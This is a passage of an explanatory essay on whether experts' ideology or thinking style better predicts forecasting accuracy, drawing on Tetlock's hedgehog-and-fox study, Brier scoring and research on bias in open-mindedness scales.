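# Ideology and thinking style as predictors of forecasting accuracy

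## Two explanations of why some experts forecast better

Research on forecasting compares people's predictions with what happened. Much of it concerns experts on politics and economics, who advise governments, appear in newspapers and often contradict one another. When experts disagree about the future, an outsider can decide whom to trust by what they believe or by how they reason. People who listen to optimists and pessimists about artificial intelligence now face the same choice. Philip Tetlock, a social psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, spent some twenty years collecting and scoring experts' predictions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he firmly concluded that how experts reason is the better guide to their accuracy.

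The project began in the last years of the Cold War. According to David Epstein's article *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), Tetlock was 30 and by far the most junior member of a committee that discussed Soviet intentions and American policy. His renowned colleagues made contradictory predictions, and none of them changed their minds when they heard counterarguments. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that liberals feared the Reagan administration would push the conflict towards nuclear war. Conservatives mostly agreed with Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, that the Soviet Union was a totalitarian system that would go on reproducing itself. When Mikhail Gorbachev took power, neither camp turned out to be right about him, but both found ways to explain this afterwards. In his 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock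 called such a situation an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people keep their theory whatever happens. He decided that somebody should keep a record of how accurate experts' predictions were.

### What each explanation predicts

One explanation is belief content, meaning what a forecaster thinks about the world, such as left or right politics, or optimism or pessimism about progress. A political outlook contains a rough theory of how things work, and people with a truer theory ought to make better predictions. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile, because they believed the superpowers had come close to war, with forecasters who thought it was robust. The researchers expected the first group to give higher odds that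 nuclear weapons would spread, but they did not predict which group would be more accurate. That depended on whether deterrence really was fragile and on how governments responded, since a frightened state may build its own bomb or support disarmament.

The other explanation is thinking style, meaning how a forecaster handles evidence, rival views and doubt, whatever conclusion they reach. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) distinguish style from what people think about and from ability, which is how well they can think. They are most interested in the willingness to weigh evidence without unduly favouring one's prior view. Its opposite is "myside bias", the habit of defending one's own opinion and dismissing whatever contradicts it. People who are willing to weigh evidence this way could forecast better because they are more likely to notice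 cases that don't fit their favourite theory, to change their estimates when news comes in, and to stop short of certainty. Marxists and libertarians can both do this, because it doesn't depend on what the theory is.

If accuracy depends mostly on what experts believe, good forecasters should cluster in one ideological camp, and that camp should keep its lead for as long as the world works the way its members suppose. If accuracy depends mostly on how experts think, every camp should contain both good and bad forecasters. Both explanations could be partly true, since a careful reasoner with a badly mistaken theory may well forecast less accurately than a careless one whose theory happens to be right.

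Luck is another possible explanation. Mellers and colleagues describe sceptics who think that the world is unpredictable and that an accurate forecast is a lucky match between reality and somebody's preconceptions. This seems to be a bigger problem for explanations based on beliefs than for those based on thinking style, because we see only one course of history. A decade of fast growth will make economic optimists look accurate whether or not their theory is sound, and a decade of slumps will do the same for pessimists. One camp's lead over a single stretch of years is therefore weak evidence that its beliefs are better. An advantage in thinking style can show up both on questions where the optimists were right and on those where the pessimists were, which makes it easier to tell from chance.

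### Tetlock's tournament

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends" (quoted in Tschoegl and Armstrong, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, 2007). They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists (Cato Unbound, *About this Issue*, 2011). They averaged more than 12 years in their specialties. The earliest rounds date from the mid-1980s, before Gorbachev led the Soviet Union, and most of the forecasts had come due by 2003. The main questions looked one, three or five years ahead. In the 1988 round, Tetlock asked whether apartheid in South Africa would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev, and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. Experts answered questions about countries and subjects both inside and outside their professional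 expertise.

Most questions offered three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that the expert spread ten points over the three according to how likely each seemed. A question might ask whether a government would lose ground, hold steady or gain ground at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or higher. The middle option meant roughly "no change", so an expert could err by expecting too much improvement or too much decline. Tetlock also asked his experts how they had reached their forecasts and how they dealt with contrary information and failure.

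"Tournament" is a loose word for this research. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Forecasting Tournaments* that there was no formal competition with public winners and losers, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity before wary professionals would take part. Nobody therefore had much reason to try their hardest, but anonymity probably also helped by giving experts less reason to take a position for show. By contrast, Tschoegl and Armstrong point out that forecasters who sell predictions have a commercial reason to stay away from the consensus, because clients want to hear the range of possibilities.

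Sources give two very different figures for the study's size. The summary of Tetlock's 2007 talk and the Cato Unbound essay both give about 28,000 predictions, and the 2014 article by Tetlock and colleagues gives about 29,000. Tschoegl and Armstrong give 82,361 forecasts. Epstein uses the same number but calls them "probability estimates", which probably explains the difference. The larger figure is about 2.9 times the smaller one, as one would expect if the larger counts each probability an expert assigned to an outcome, the smaller counts questions answered, and most questions had three possible outcomes. A minority of two-outcome questions would account for the ratio being slightly below three. For instance, 28,000 answers to about 26,400 three-outcome questions and 1,600 two-outcome ones would produce the larger total.

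None of these writers reconciles the two counts, so this explanation is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The smaller count is the better measure of how much judgment went into the study, because once someone has assigned probabilities to two of three outcomes, the third is fixed. It works out to roughly 100 predictions per person. For comparing kinds of expert, the relevant sample size is the 284 experts, rather than either count of predictions.

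### Scoring a probability

Forecasts without numbers are hard to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues observe that "might happen" can mean a chance as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and that forecasters who seem to be wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or will still happen. Tetlock also wanted a method that no political side could dismiss as a trick by its opponents. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, he proposes asking experts many questions and applying "no-favoritism scoring rules" to the answers, so that the peculiarities of particular cases cancel out.

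The scoring rule is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Mellers and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns 75% to one of two outcomes and 25% to the other, and the 75% outcome occurs. Both probabilities are off by 0.25, so the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Had the 25% outcome occurred, both would have been off by 0.75 and the score would have been 1.125.

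The scoring works the same way with three outcomes. Suppose an optimist gives high growth a 60% chance, middling growth 30% and low growth 10%. If growth is high, the score is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26. If growth is middling, it is 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86, which is worse than the 0.67 a forecaster would get by giving all three outcomes equal odds.

Some writers calculate the Brier score by squaring only the gap between the forecast and the result for the event itself, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* does. A person who always answers 50% then scores 0.25, compared with 0.5 when the squared gaps for both outcomes are added together. Scores from different studies can be compared directly only if the studies use the same version.

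Squaring the gaps means that forecasters do best by reporting what they really think. Suppose someone correctly believes that an event is 75% likely. If they say 75%, their average score over many such questions will be 0.375. If they round up to certainty, they will score a perfect 0 three times out of four and the worst possible 2 the fourth time, for an average of 0.5. If they play safe and say 50%, they will score 0.5 every time, so their average will also be 0.5.

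A Brier score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. *Brier score composition* (van Gelder, 2015) calls this resolution and describes it as making different forecasts for different circumstances.

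Suppose three people forecast the same 100 yes-or-no events, of which 30 happen. Anna knows the overall rate and says 30% every time. Ben picks out 40 events as more likely and says 60% for each, and 24 of them happen. He says 10% for each of the other 60 events, and 6 of them happen. Clara sorts the events into the same two groups but says 100% for the more likely group and 0% for the rest.

| Forecaster | Calibration | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
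|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | perfect | none | 0.42 |
| Ben | perfect | good | 0.30 |
| Clara | poor | same as Ben's | 0.44 |

Clara knows as much as Ben about which events are likely, but she still finishes behind Anna, who knows only the overall rate. For anyone with only that knowledge, these 100 events carry 0.42 of unavoidable uncertainty. Sorting the events as Ben and Clara do reduces this by 0.12, but Clara's overconfidence adds 0.14. Much of the case for thinking style depends on whether real experts are overconfident like Clara, and whether some kinds of expert are more so than others.

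### Hedgehogs and foxes, boomsters and doomsters

Tetlock took his names for the two styles from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made the line famous in a 1953 essay on Tolstoy. In Tetlock's use, a hedgehog is an expert who explains most things by one big idea and holds to it confidently. A fox draws on many partial ideas, expects exceptions and revises readily. According to Gardner and Tetlock, hedgehogs call things "certain" or "impossible" and build up their case with "moreover", while foxes say "maybe" and often qualify their points with "however". Most people are neither pure fox nor pure hedgehog. Tetlock used a questionnaire to classify his experts.

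The names "boomster" and "doomster", by contrast, describe what people believe. A boomster is optimistic about growth, technology and human ingenuity, and expects people to invent their way around shortages and other limits. A doomster expects them to fail. In Tetlock's scheme, either can be a hedgehog or a fox. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, he lists a libertarian hedgehog, a socialist hedgehog, a doomster hedgehog who thinks we are on the edge of apocalypse, and a boomster hedgehog. Each has a single guiding idea and great confidence in it. A doomster fox might think the outlook for the environment is bad, but could name several trends that point the other way and would put the chance of a given disaster in the next five years at 15%.

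Tetlock concludes in his opening chapter that "what experts think matters far less than how they think," and that foxes are the people to ask for realistic odds. The quoted sentence combines two claims, that beliefs matter little to accuracy and that thinking style matters a lot, and either could be false while the other is true. Boomsters might beat doomsters by a wide margin on many kinds of question while foxes still beat hedgehogs inside each camp. Or it might be that neither an expert's camp nor their style predicts accuracy. "Far less" also leaves room for beliefs to matter somewhat. Because the claim is a comparison, testing it requires measuring beliefs and style separately in the same people.

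## How beliefs and thinking style are measured separately

Tetlock measured beliefs and thinking style by asking his experts how much they agreed or disagreed with various statements. A single answer is unreliable because people misread statements or agree with them for odd reasons, so he used factor analysis. This statistical method finds groups of answers that rise and fall together across respondents and combines each group into one score.

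People who think markets work best when governments leave them alone usually also oppose redistributing income, so their answers to those two statements largely repeat each other. Those answers are much less useful for predicting whether the same person thinks the United Nations can restrain a great power. Answers about the UN tend to go with answers about treaties and international courts, so they form a separate group. The calculation gives each statement a weight for how strongly it belongs to a group, and a respondent's score is roughly the sum of their weighted answers. The researcher then names the group after reading the statements with the largest weights. The dimensions found depend on which statements the survey includes, so a survey with no statements about religion cannot produce a religious dimension.

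Tetlock identified three dimensions of belief. The left-right dimension mostly concerns markets, inequality and the role of the state. The second separates realists, who think that states pursue power and security in a world where nobody can enforce the rules, from institutionalists, who think that international bodies and agreements increasingly restrain states. The third runs from optimistic "boomsters" to pessimistic "doomsters". Every expert has a position on all three, and these can combine in unexpected ways. For example, a socialist who expects automation to abolish poverty is a left-wing boomster, and a conservative who expects overpopulation to ruin civilisation is a right-wing doomster.

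### What the questions look like

The Good Judgment Project reused several of these scales. Tetlock and Mellers led this team in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies from 2011. Volunteers had to take about two hours of tests before they could make forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's *Survey Results*, the feedback they received afterwards, includes sample statements and average scores. All four scales below run from 1 to 7. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.

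| Scale (1 to 7) | Sample statement | Agreement counts as | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal to conservative | "Free markets function well with minimal government intervention" | conservative | 3.69 | 1.56 |
| Realist to institutionalist | "International institutions increasingly constrain the conduct of nation-states" | institutionalist | 3.73 | 0.76 |
| Low to high need for closure | "I prefer interacting with people whose opinions are very different from my own" | low need for closure | 3.29 | 0.57 |
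| Fox to hedgehog | "I often step outside my preferred framework and look at events from other perspectives" | fox | 3.81 | 0.52 |

The feedback has no boomster–doomster score. Need for closure is the wish for a definite answer and a dislike of ambiguity, and Tetlock drew on it when he designed his fox–hedgehog scale. The first two statements in the table are about the economy and world politics, and the other two are about the respondent's own habits. Using statements about the world to measure beliefs and statements about the respondent to measure style is the basic way to separate the two, and it seems to work well in these four examples.

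Separating beliefs from thinking style works less well for the scale Tetlock used in his own study. Overcoming Bias' *Quiz*, a blog post based on the appendix to his 2005 book, lists all 13 statements and converts his weights into points. Respondents' own judgment of whether they are a hedgehog or a fox has the largest weight, 7 points. Disliking questions that have many possible answers counts 6 points towards hedgehog, and being eager to hear a different opinion after making up one's mind counts 5 towards fox.

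Four of the other statements are claims about the world. They concern whether scholars tend to exaggerate its complexity, whether simple explanations of politics are within reach, whether politics is more like a cloud than a clock, and whether people give up good ideas too soon more often than they cling to bad ones. They account for 17 of the 54 points. These beliefs aren't obviously left-wing or right-wing, but one of them could affect accuracy directly. Someone who thinks politics is cloudlike, and so hard to predict, will probably avoid forecasts near 0% or 100%. If they are right about politics, this belief will improve their calibration even if they are no better than anyone else at weighing evidence.

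The measures of thinking style also overlap less than their descriptions suggest. Mellers and colleagues used three in the Good Judgment Project: the fox–hedgehog measure, need for closure, and actively open-minded thinking, which is a questionnaire measure of willingness to seek and weigh evidence against one's own view. More open-minded people had less need for closure, but the correlation was only -0.20. Hedgehogs had more need for closure, with a correlation of 0.24. These correlations are weak partly because the scales are noisy. Reliability, which measures how consistent the answers within a scale are from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for open-mindedness and 0.55 for need for closure. Correcting for this noise would strengthen the first correlation only to about -0.33. "Thinking style" therefore covers several loosely related traits, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

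It is also unclear which fox–hedgehog measure was used. Mellers and colleagues describe a single question with a five-point answer, and interpret the average of 3.82 as slightly hedgehog-like. But their table of results has scores as high as 6, and the average and spread almost exactly match those of the seven-point scale in the volunteers' feedback, where 3.8 is slightly on the fox side of the middle. They probably analysed the seven-point scale and misread its direction.

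### Direction and extremity

A belief score shows both direction, which is the side of the middle a person is on, and extremity, which is how far they are from it. The middle of the Good Judgment Project's left–right scale is 4. If Nora, on the left, scores 1.5 and Viktor, on the right, scores 6.5, their directions are opposite but each has an extremity of 2.5.

Suppose Nora and Viktor both have an average Brier score of 0.70, while colleagues who score 4 average 0.60 (lower is better). A plot of Brier scores against left–right scores is V-shaped, and the best straight line through it is flat. The correlation is zero, so a researcher may well report that politics has nothing to do with accuracy. But if Brier scores are plotted against distance from the middle, the line rises from 0.60 to 0.70, which shows that extremity matters a good deal. If the averages were instead 0.70 for Nora, 0.65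 for the moderates and 0.60 for Viktor, accuracy would vary with direction but not with extremity.

Extremity is harder than direction to classify as belief or thinking style. An extreme opinion is a belief, but a hedgehog who applies the same idea everywhere will tend to hold extreme opinions. In an interview with the journalist Jonah Lehrer, excerpted in The Dish's *Pundits* (2011), Tetlock said that some experts began with a big idea about human nature or economics and deduced their forecasts from it, and that "the positions they reached were easier to classify ideologically". This is close to saying that hedgehogs are more extreme than foxes. If so, an apparent effect of extremity on accuracy could be an effect of style, or the other way round.

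The middle of the scale is also ambiguous. Somebody with no political opinions will score about 4, but so will somebody who strongly agrees with half of the liberal statements and half of the conservative ones.

### Whether rigid thinking belongs to the right

If questions about thinking style also measure political opinions, then the style score is partly a measure of ideology. Psychologists were arguing about this problem long before Tetlock's study. In *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), Theodor Adorno and colleagues linked rigid thinking to the political right. Milton Rokeach, an American psychologist, objected that communists could be just as closed-minded and that a scale built around right-wing opinions would miss them. His book *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960) introduced a dogmatism scale meant to measure how people hold their beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. For example,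 a devout Catholic and a devout Marxist could both agree with its statement that probably only one of the world's philosophies is correct.

Later dogmatism scales were less neutral than researchers assumed. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 paper which found that typical scales contain many ideological statements. A conservative can score as dogmatic on such a scale just by holding conservative views.

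Measuring beliefs and thinking style separately matters for a long dispute among psychologists about where rigid thinking is most common. Some think it is more common on the right, some think it is about equally common in every political camp because all groups resist facts that embarrass them, and others think it is most common at both extremes. The best-known case for the first view is a 2003 meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier studies, by John Jost and colleagues. It found that conservatism had an average correlation of 0.34 with dogmatism and intolerance of ambiguity, and of 0.26 with needs for order, structure and closure. Bowes and colleagues point out that the paper uses "rigid" or "rigidity" 23 times without defining it.

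Thomas Costello and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis in 2023, covering 708 results from about 188,000 people. Social conservatism, which covers areas such as religion, family and tradition, was robustly linked to rigidity. The link with economic conservatism was small and inconsistent, and was not statistically significant outside the United States. They also concluded that earlier research had overestimated the overall link between conservatism and rigidity, partly because some questionnaires for the two had overlapping content, and partly because researchers relied heavily on American and unrepresentative samples.

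Bowes and colleagues tried to settle the matter with an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. The team included Tetlock, Costello and advocates of all three positions. They listed 44 measures of rigidity and rejected any that even one member considered flawed or mixed up with ideology. The only measure left was whether people change their minds when they see evidence. The rejection of the other 43 is a bad sign for studies that rely on a single questionnaire.

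For the experiment, the team wrote political statements in matched pairs, one flattering to the left and one to the right. In one pair, one statement was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the other was that state economies do better under Republican governors. The team tested the statements on about 2,000 people beforehand to check that the set as a whole favoured neither side, and picked sources that both sides trusted about equally. Each participant saw one statement from each pair, rated its accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting it, and rated it again. The less the rating moved towards the evidence, the more rigid the team considered the participant. The team measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative.

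In the first study, of 2,455 Americans, liberals moved 20.4 points on average and conservatives 17.7. In the second, of 3,726 people, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. These gaps are about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap almost completely. In the combined data, people one standard deviation more conservative updated 0.6 to 1.0 points less, and people one standard deviation more extreme updated 1.0 to 1.5 points less. Differences between people accounted for about a quarter of the variation in updating, so some people do seem to revise more readily than others, but neither the direction nor the extremity of their politics predicts well who they are.

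The measure treats a bigger move towards the evidence as better in every case, although someone who already knows the research on a question has good reason not to move much. People with extreme views may be more likely to know the research already. The participants were also ordinary Americans in 2022, and Tetlock's experts may differ from them. Still, this is the fairest test of the question so far, and it found a far weaker link between politics and rigidity than Jost and colleagues reported.

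### A slanted open-mindedness scale

In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023), Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak describe a bias they found in a scale of actively open-minded thinking that Stanovich had helped create. Other researchers had reported correlations of about -0.6 to -0.7 between open-mindedness and religiosity, which suggested that being religious was nearly the same as being closed-minded. In Stanovich's own studies, the correlation was usually between -0.25 and -0.40.

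The short scales' extreme results seemed to come from a group of statements that Stanovich and two colleagues had added in 1999, such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." These statements made up 50% to 71% of the short scales but only 24% to 30% of his long ones. Stanovich and Toplak suspected that religious and secular people read the word "belief" differently. A secular person may think of an everyday opinion, such as preferring one brand of cola, and readily agree to revise it. A religious person is more likely to think of their belief in God, which makes the statement much harder to agree with.

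In a 2019 paper, Stanovich and Toplak found experimentally that using the word "belief" in statements measuring actively open-minded thinking inflated the scale's correlation with religiosity and, to a lesser extent, with political ideology. When another team replaced "belief" with "opinion" in 2020, the scale's correlation with religious belief weakened from -0.42 to -0.20. The other statements on the scale predicted superstition and belief in conspiracy theories just as well, so the statements containing "belief" had added bias without adding much information. Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a 13-item scale that avoids the word, and they think the real correlation with religiosity is between -0.20 and -0.30.

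They say nobody noticed the problem for twenty years because everyone who wrote the statements was secular, and they admit that they would have looked for one sooner if the results had come out the other way. The same problem can arise with other traits. A passage from the 2019 paper that appears in The College Fix's *Study finds need for intellectual diversity in psychological sciences* describes research on intolerance in which the link with conservatism virtually disappears once researchers also ask about groups that liberals tend to dislike, such as businesspeople, the wealthy and the military.

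The Good Judgment Project measured open-mindedness with a seven-item scale. Stanovich and Toplak found the largest share of slanted statements in short scales, so the project's scores may have the same problem.

A more worrying finding for the style explanation is that open-mindedness scales do not predict whether people avoid myside bias, although that is practically what they are supposed to measure. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox because the same scales predict performance on most other tests of rational thinking. If high scorers forecast better, that wouldn't show they are fairer to the other side, since they may be more reflective or more careful with probabilities.

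### How much the overlap matters

Despite these problems, beliefs and thinking style are different things. Dolan (2026), in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology*, reports on a study finding that open-mindedness and liberalism often go together but are distinct traits, and that open-mindedness better predicts sound reasoning. Style seems easiest to separate from economic left-right beliefs. It is harder to separate from religion and social conservatism, because of the content of the scales and a modest real correlation. It is hardest to separate from extremity and from beliefs about how predictable politics is, because Tetlock's idea of a hedgehog includes both.

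Overlap between ideology and thinking style could make conservatives look slightly worse at forecasting even if politics had no effect on accuracy. Suppose that hedgehog scores have a correlation of 0.3 with worse forecasting and 0.26 with conservatism, the figure Jost and colleagues found for needs for order, structure and closure. Conservatism would then have a correlation of about 0.08 (0.3 × 0.26) with worse forecasting, purely because of style. With the much weaker link that Bowes and colleagues found, the correlation would be less than 0.02. In a study of 284 experts, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so overlap of this size could not by itself produce a convincing gap between left and right.

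Slanted questions are more of a problem when researchers control for style, that is, compare members of different camps who have the same style score. If the scale makes religious conservatives look less open-minded than they are, a religious conservative will be more open-minded than a liberal with the same score. If open-mindedness improves accuracy, the conservatives will then forecast more accurately, and the researcher will wrongly credit their beliefs.

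The error can also make thinking style look more predictive than it is. If a scale gives higher scores for secular or liberal opinions, and events over the period turn out as secular liberals expected, high scorers will have better Brier scores even if open-mindedness has no effect on accuracy. This is another reason to check the effect of thinking style within each ideological camp, and on questions that resolved as each camp expected.

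## What Tetlock's study found about left and right, optimists and pessimists

Tetlock tested whether experts' background and status, the content of their beliefs, or their thinking style predicted their accuracy. Background and status predicted almost nothing, beliefs predicted a little, and thinking style predicted the most.

Optimists ("boomsters") and pessimists ("doomsters") did differ in accuracy, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post that goes through the results in Tetlock's book in detail. The effect was weak but statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A simpler version of the results, without this exception, is better known. According to the summary of Tetlock's 2007 talk, "optimists did no better or worse than pessimists", and only thinking style showed a consistent pattern.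 Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, likewise describes style as "the one dimension" that separated accurate experts from inaccurate ones.

### Background and status

Education, years of experience, working inside or outside a university, and access to classified information made no significant difference to accuracy. The strongest result in this group was that better-known experts did slightly worse. This may be related to which experts the media prefer. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock describes a producer choosing between a guest who confidently expects a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who thinks the status quo will probably continue. The coup makes better television, although Tetlock says that people generally predict too much change in the short term. Fame may therefore be partly a sign of a hedgehog's style.

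Knowledge seems to help forecasters up to a point and then stop helping. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the writer Dan Gardner and Tetlock put that point at roughly the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts. Comparing the experts with one another doesn't show that knowledge is useless, because, as Collins notes, they typically had doctorates. A trait that most people in a sample share can't do much to explain why some of them are more accurate than others.

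### Left and right, boomsters and doomsters

Neither forecasters' left-right politics nor where they stood between realism and institutionalism had a significant effect on their accuracy. On all the belief dimensions, moderates generally did somewhat better than extremists.

The boomster-doomster result is harder to interpret because Overcoming Bias doesn't report the size of the effect or which side did better. *Get A Bigger Grain Of Salt* (The Dish, 2011) reprints part of Ronald Bailey's review of *Future Babble*, a book by Gardner that draws on Tetlock's work. Bailey writes that optimists gave rosy scenarios far too much probability and that doomsters "did even worse" with bleak ones. This suggests that the boomsters came out slightly ahead, but the evidence is weak because Bailey is summarising Gardner, who is summarising Tetlock. Overrating favourite scenarios is also only one way to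 lose accuracy. A doomster who exaggerates every danger may still be good at telling which countries are in more danger than others, which would improve their score.

Even a clear lead in accuracy for the boomsters might be partly due to the period. The Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange and South Africa abandoned apartheid through negotiation, although Yugoslavia and Rwanda had terrible wars.

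Tetlock's claim in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* is narrower than the popular one. He writes that the winners and losers did not cluster the way partisans of left and right, or of fashionable academic schools, had expected. This is consistent with the null results for left-right politics and realism, but he doesn't mention optimists and pessimists in that sentence.

### Foxes, hedgehogs and simple rules

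Thinking style had the strongest correlation with accuracy, significant at the 1% level. Overcoming Bias gives average scores for foxes, hedgehogs and several mechanical methods. Unlike with the Brier score, higher is better, and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation for each case | 0.035 |
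| Aggressive extrapolation for each case | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Actual frequencies over the whole period | 0.000 |
| Chance ("chimps") | -0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | -0.025 |
| Recent frequencies, restrictive version | -0.025 |
| Recent frequencies, expansive version | -0.045 |

The "chimps" give equal odds to every outcome. The extrapolation rules predict that whatever has been happening will continue. The models at the top are statistical equations that predict a quantity, such as economic growth, from its own past values and those of related quantities. The method that uses actual frequencies has an unfair advantage because those frequencies include events the experts could not yet have known about.

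Foxes did modestly better than chance and hedgehogs did worse. The gap between them is 0.040, which is half the gap between chance and the best models and four times the gap between chance and the average expert. The popular summary that experts barely beat a chimp therefore hides a good deal of variation.

Foxes lost to both extrapolation rules, however. Gardner and Tetlock write that the better group of experts sometimes beat extrapolation, but the average fox did not, so they presumably mean the best foxes or particular kinds of question. Foxes did beat the rules based on how often things had happened in the recent past, so Tschoegl and Armstrong are too harsh when they say that neither foxes nor hedgehogs beat simple rules. The recent-frequency rules did worse than chance, which shows that a simple rule's accuracy depends on whether the pattern it assumes holds.

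The book also reports accuracy as the share of the variation in outcomes that forecasts explained. The best foxes explained about 20% and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, while the autoregressive models averaged 47%. Comparing the best foxes with the worst hedgehogs exaggerates the typical difference between the two groups. These percentages are also different from the share of the differences in accuracy between experts that style explains. If style and accuracy had a correlation of 0.30, for example, style would explain 9% of those differences (0.30 squared), and other traits, luck and measurement error would account for the rest.

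Hedgehogs could do worse than chance despite knowing something about the future because, like Clara in the earlier example, they were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when his experts were 90% confident, the event happened only about 70% of the time. Suppose an expert does this on yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is 0.02 when the event happens and 1.62 when it doesn't, so the average is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% gets the same score, so overconfidence cancels the whole benefit of the expert's knowledge. If the expert had said 70%, the average would have been a better 0.42.

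Collins reports that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. Avoiding extreme probabilities can improve calibration, but it doesn't help forecasters tell which events are more likely than others. The foxes' better discrimination suggests that they had more insight as well as more caution.

### Defences of the hedgehogs

Some hedgehogs objected to the scoring, saying that they had nearly been right or had made "the right mistake" by erring on the safe side. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these arguments, but according to Collins no adjustment closed the gap. Others said that their theories were about long-term trends, which five-year questions could not capture. This may be true of some individual hedgehogs, but it can't explain the group's scores, because hedgehogs believed in many incompatible theories and only a few of them could be right about the long term.

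The economist John Cochrane objected that hedgehogs are good at conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to growth if a government cut taxes, whereas Tetlock mostly asked what would happen. Gardner and Tetlock reply in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that experts seem to be no better at predicting economic or military outcomes than at predicting changes of policy or regime, the usual conditions in such forecasts. They add that experts become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events. But they admit that Cochrane's idea is hard to test, because when a conditional forecast fails, the forecaster can always say that the government didn't adopt quite the right policy.

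They find another defence more plausible: hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the correct forecasts of very surprising events. The summary of the 2007 talk mentions the civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, along with bold forecasts that failed, including a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. Whether the correct forecasts are worth the false alarms depends on what the forecasts are for. A government planning for disasters may want to hear from somebody who is usually wrong, but foxes are still the better choice for realistic odds.

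The foxes lost their lead in one exercise. Tetlock asked some experts to split a question into many detailed scenarios and give a probability to each. For the question of whether Quebec would leave Canada, the scenarios combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. Probabilities that cover every possibility should add up to 1, but the experts' totals averaged 1.58, and the foxes' averaged 2.09. Even after the foxes corrected their totals, they were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit their theories, so the exercise hardly affected them. Openness to many possibilities seems to help only if the forecaster can also reject the far-fetched ones.

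### Extremity mattered mainly for hedgehogs

Moderates did better than extremists, but how much better depended on thinking style, which statisticians call an interaction. Extremists did far worse than moderates among hedgehogs, while among foxes it made little difference whether someone's political views were extreme or moderate.

According to the Cato Unbound reply to Cochrane, hedgehogs are also overrepresented at the extremes of opinion. This makes the interaction between thinking style and extremism easy to miss. Suppose that the average Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.60 for moderate foxes, 0.61 for extreme foxes, 0.64 for moderate hedgehogs and 0.74 for extreme hedgehogs, and that hedgehogs make up 80% of the extremists but 40% of the moderates. The extremists then average 0.71 and the moderates 0.62. A researcher who looked only at these two averages would distrust every forecaster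 with extreme views, even though the extreme foxes are almost as accurate as the moderate ones.

An extreme belief seems to do most harm when its holder forecasts directly from it, without checking it against other ideas. Extreme hedgehogs might instead have done worse than moderate hedgehogs only because their thinking style was more rigid. But extreme foxes should then also have done noticeably worse than moderate foxes, and they did not.

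Expertise showed a similar pattern. Foxes were more accurate on their own subjects than on subjects outside their field, while hedgehogs were less accurate on their own subjects. Collins lists expertise among the things that made no difference, which is right on average, but the average combines a gain for foxes with a loss for hedgehogs.

### Comparing people with the same style

Researchers can test whether beliefs predict forecasting accuracy independently of thinking style by calculating a partial correlation that controls for style.

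This takes three steps. The researcher predicts each expert's accuracy from their thinking style and records how far the actual accuracy is above or below the prediction. They do the same for belief, recording how much further left or right each expert is than their style would suggest. Then they calculate the correlation between these two sets of leftovers, which contain nothing that style can predict. There is a shortcut that needs only the three ordinary correlations. With B for belief, A for accuracy and S for style, it is:

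r(BA, controlling for S) = [r(BA) − r(BS) × r(SA)] ÷ √{[1 − r(BS)²] × [1 − r(SA)²]}

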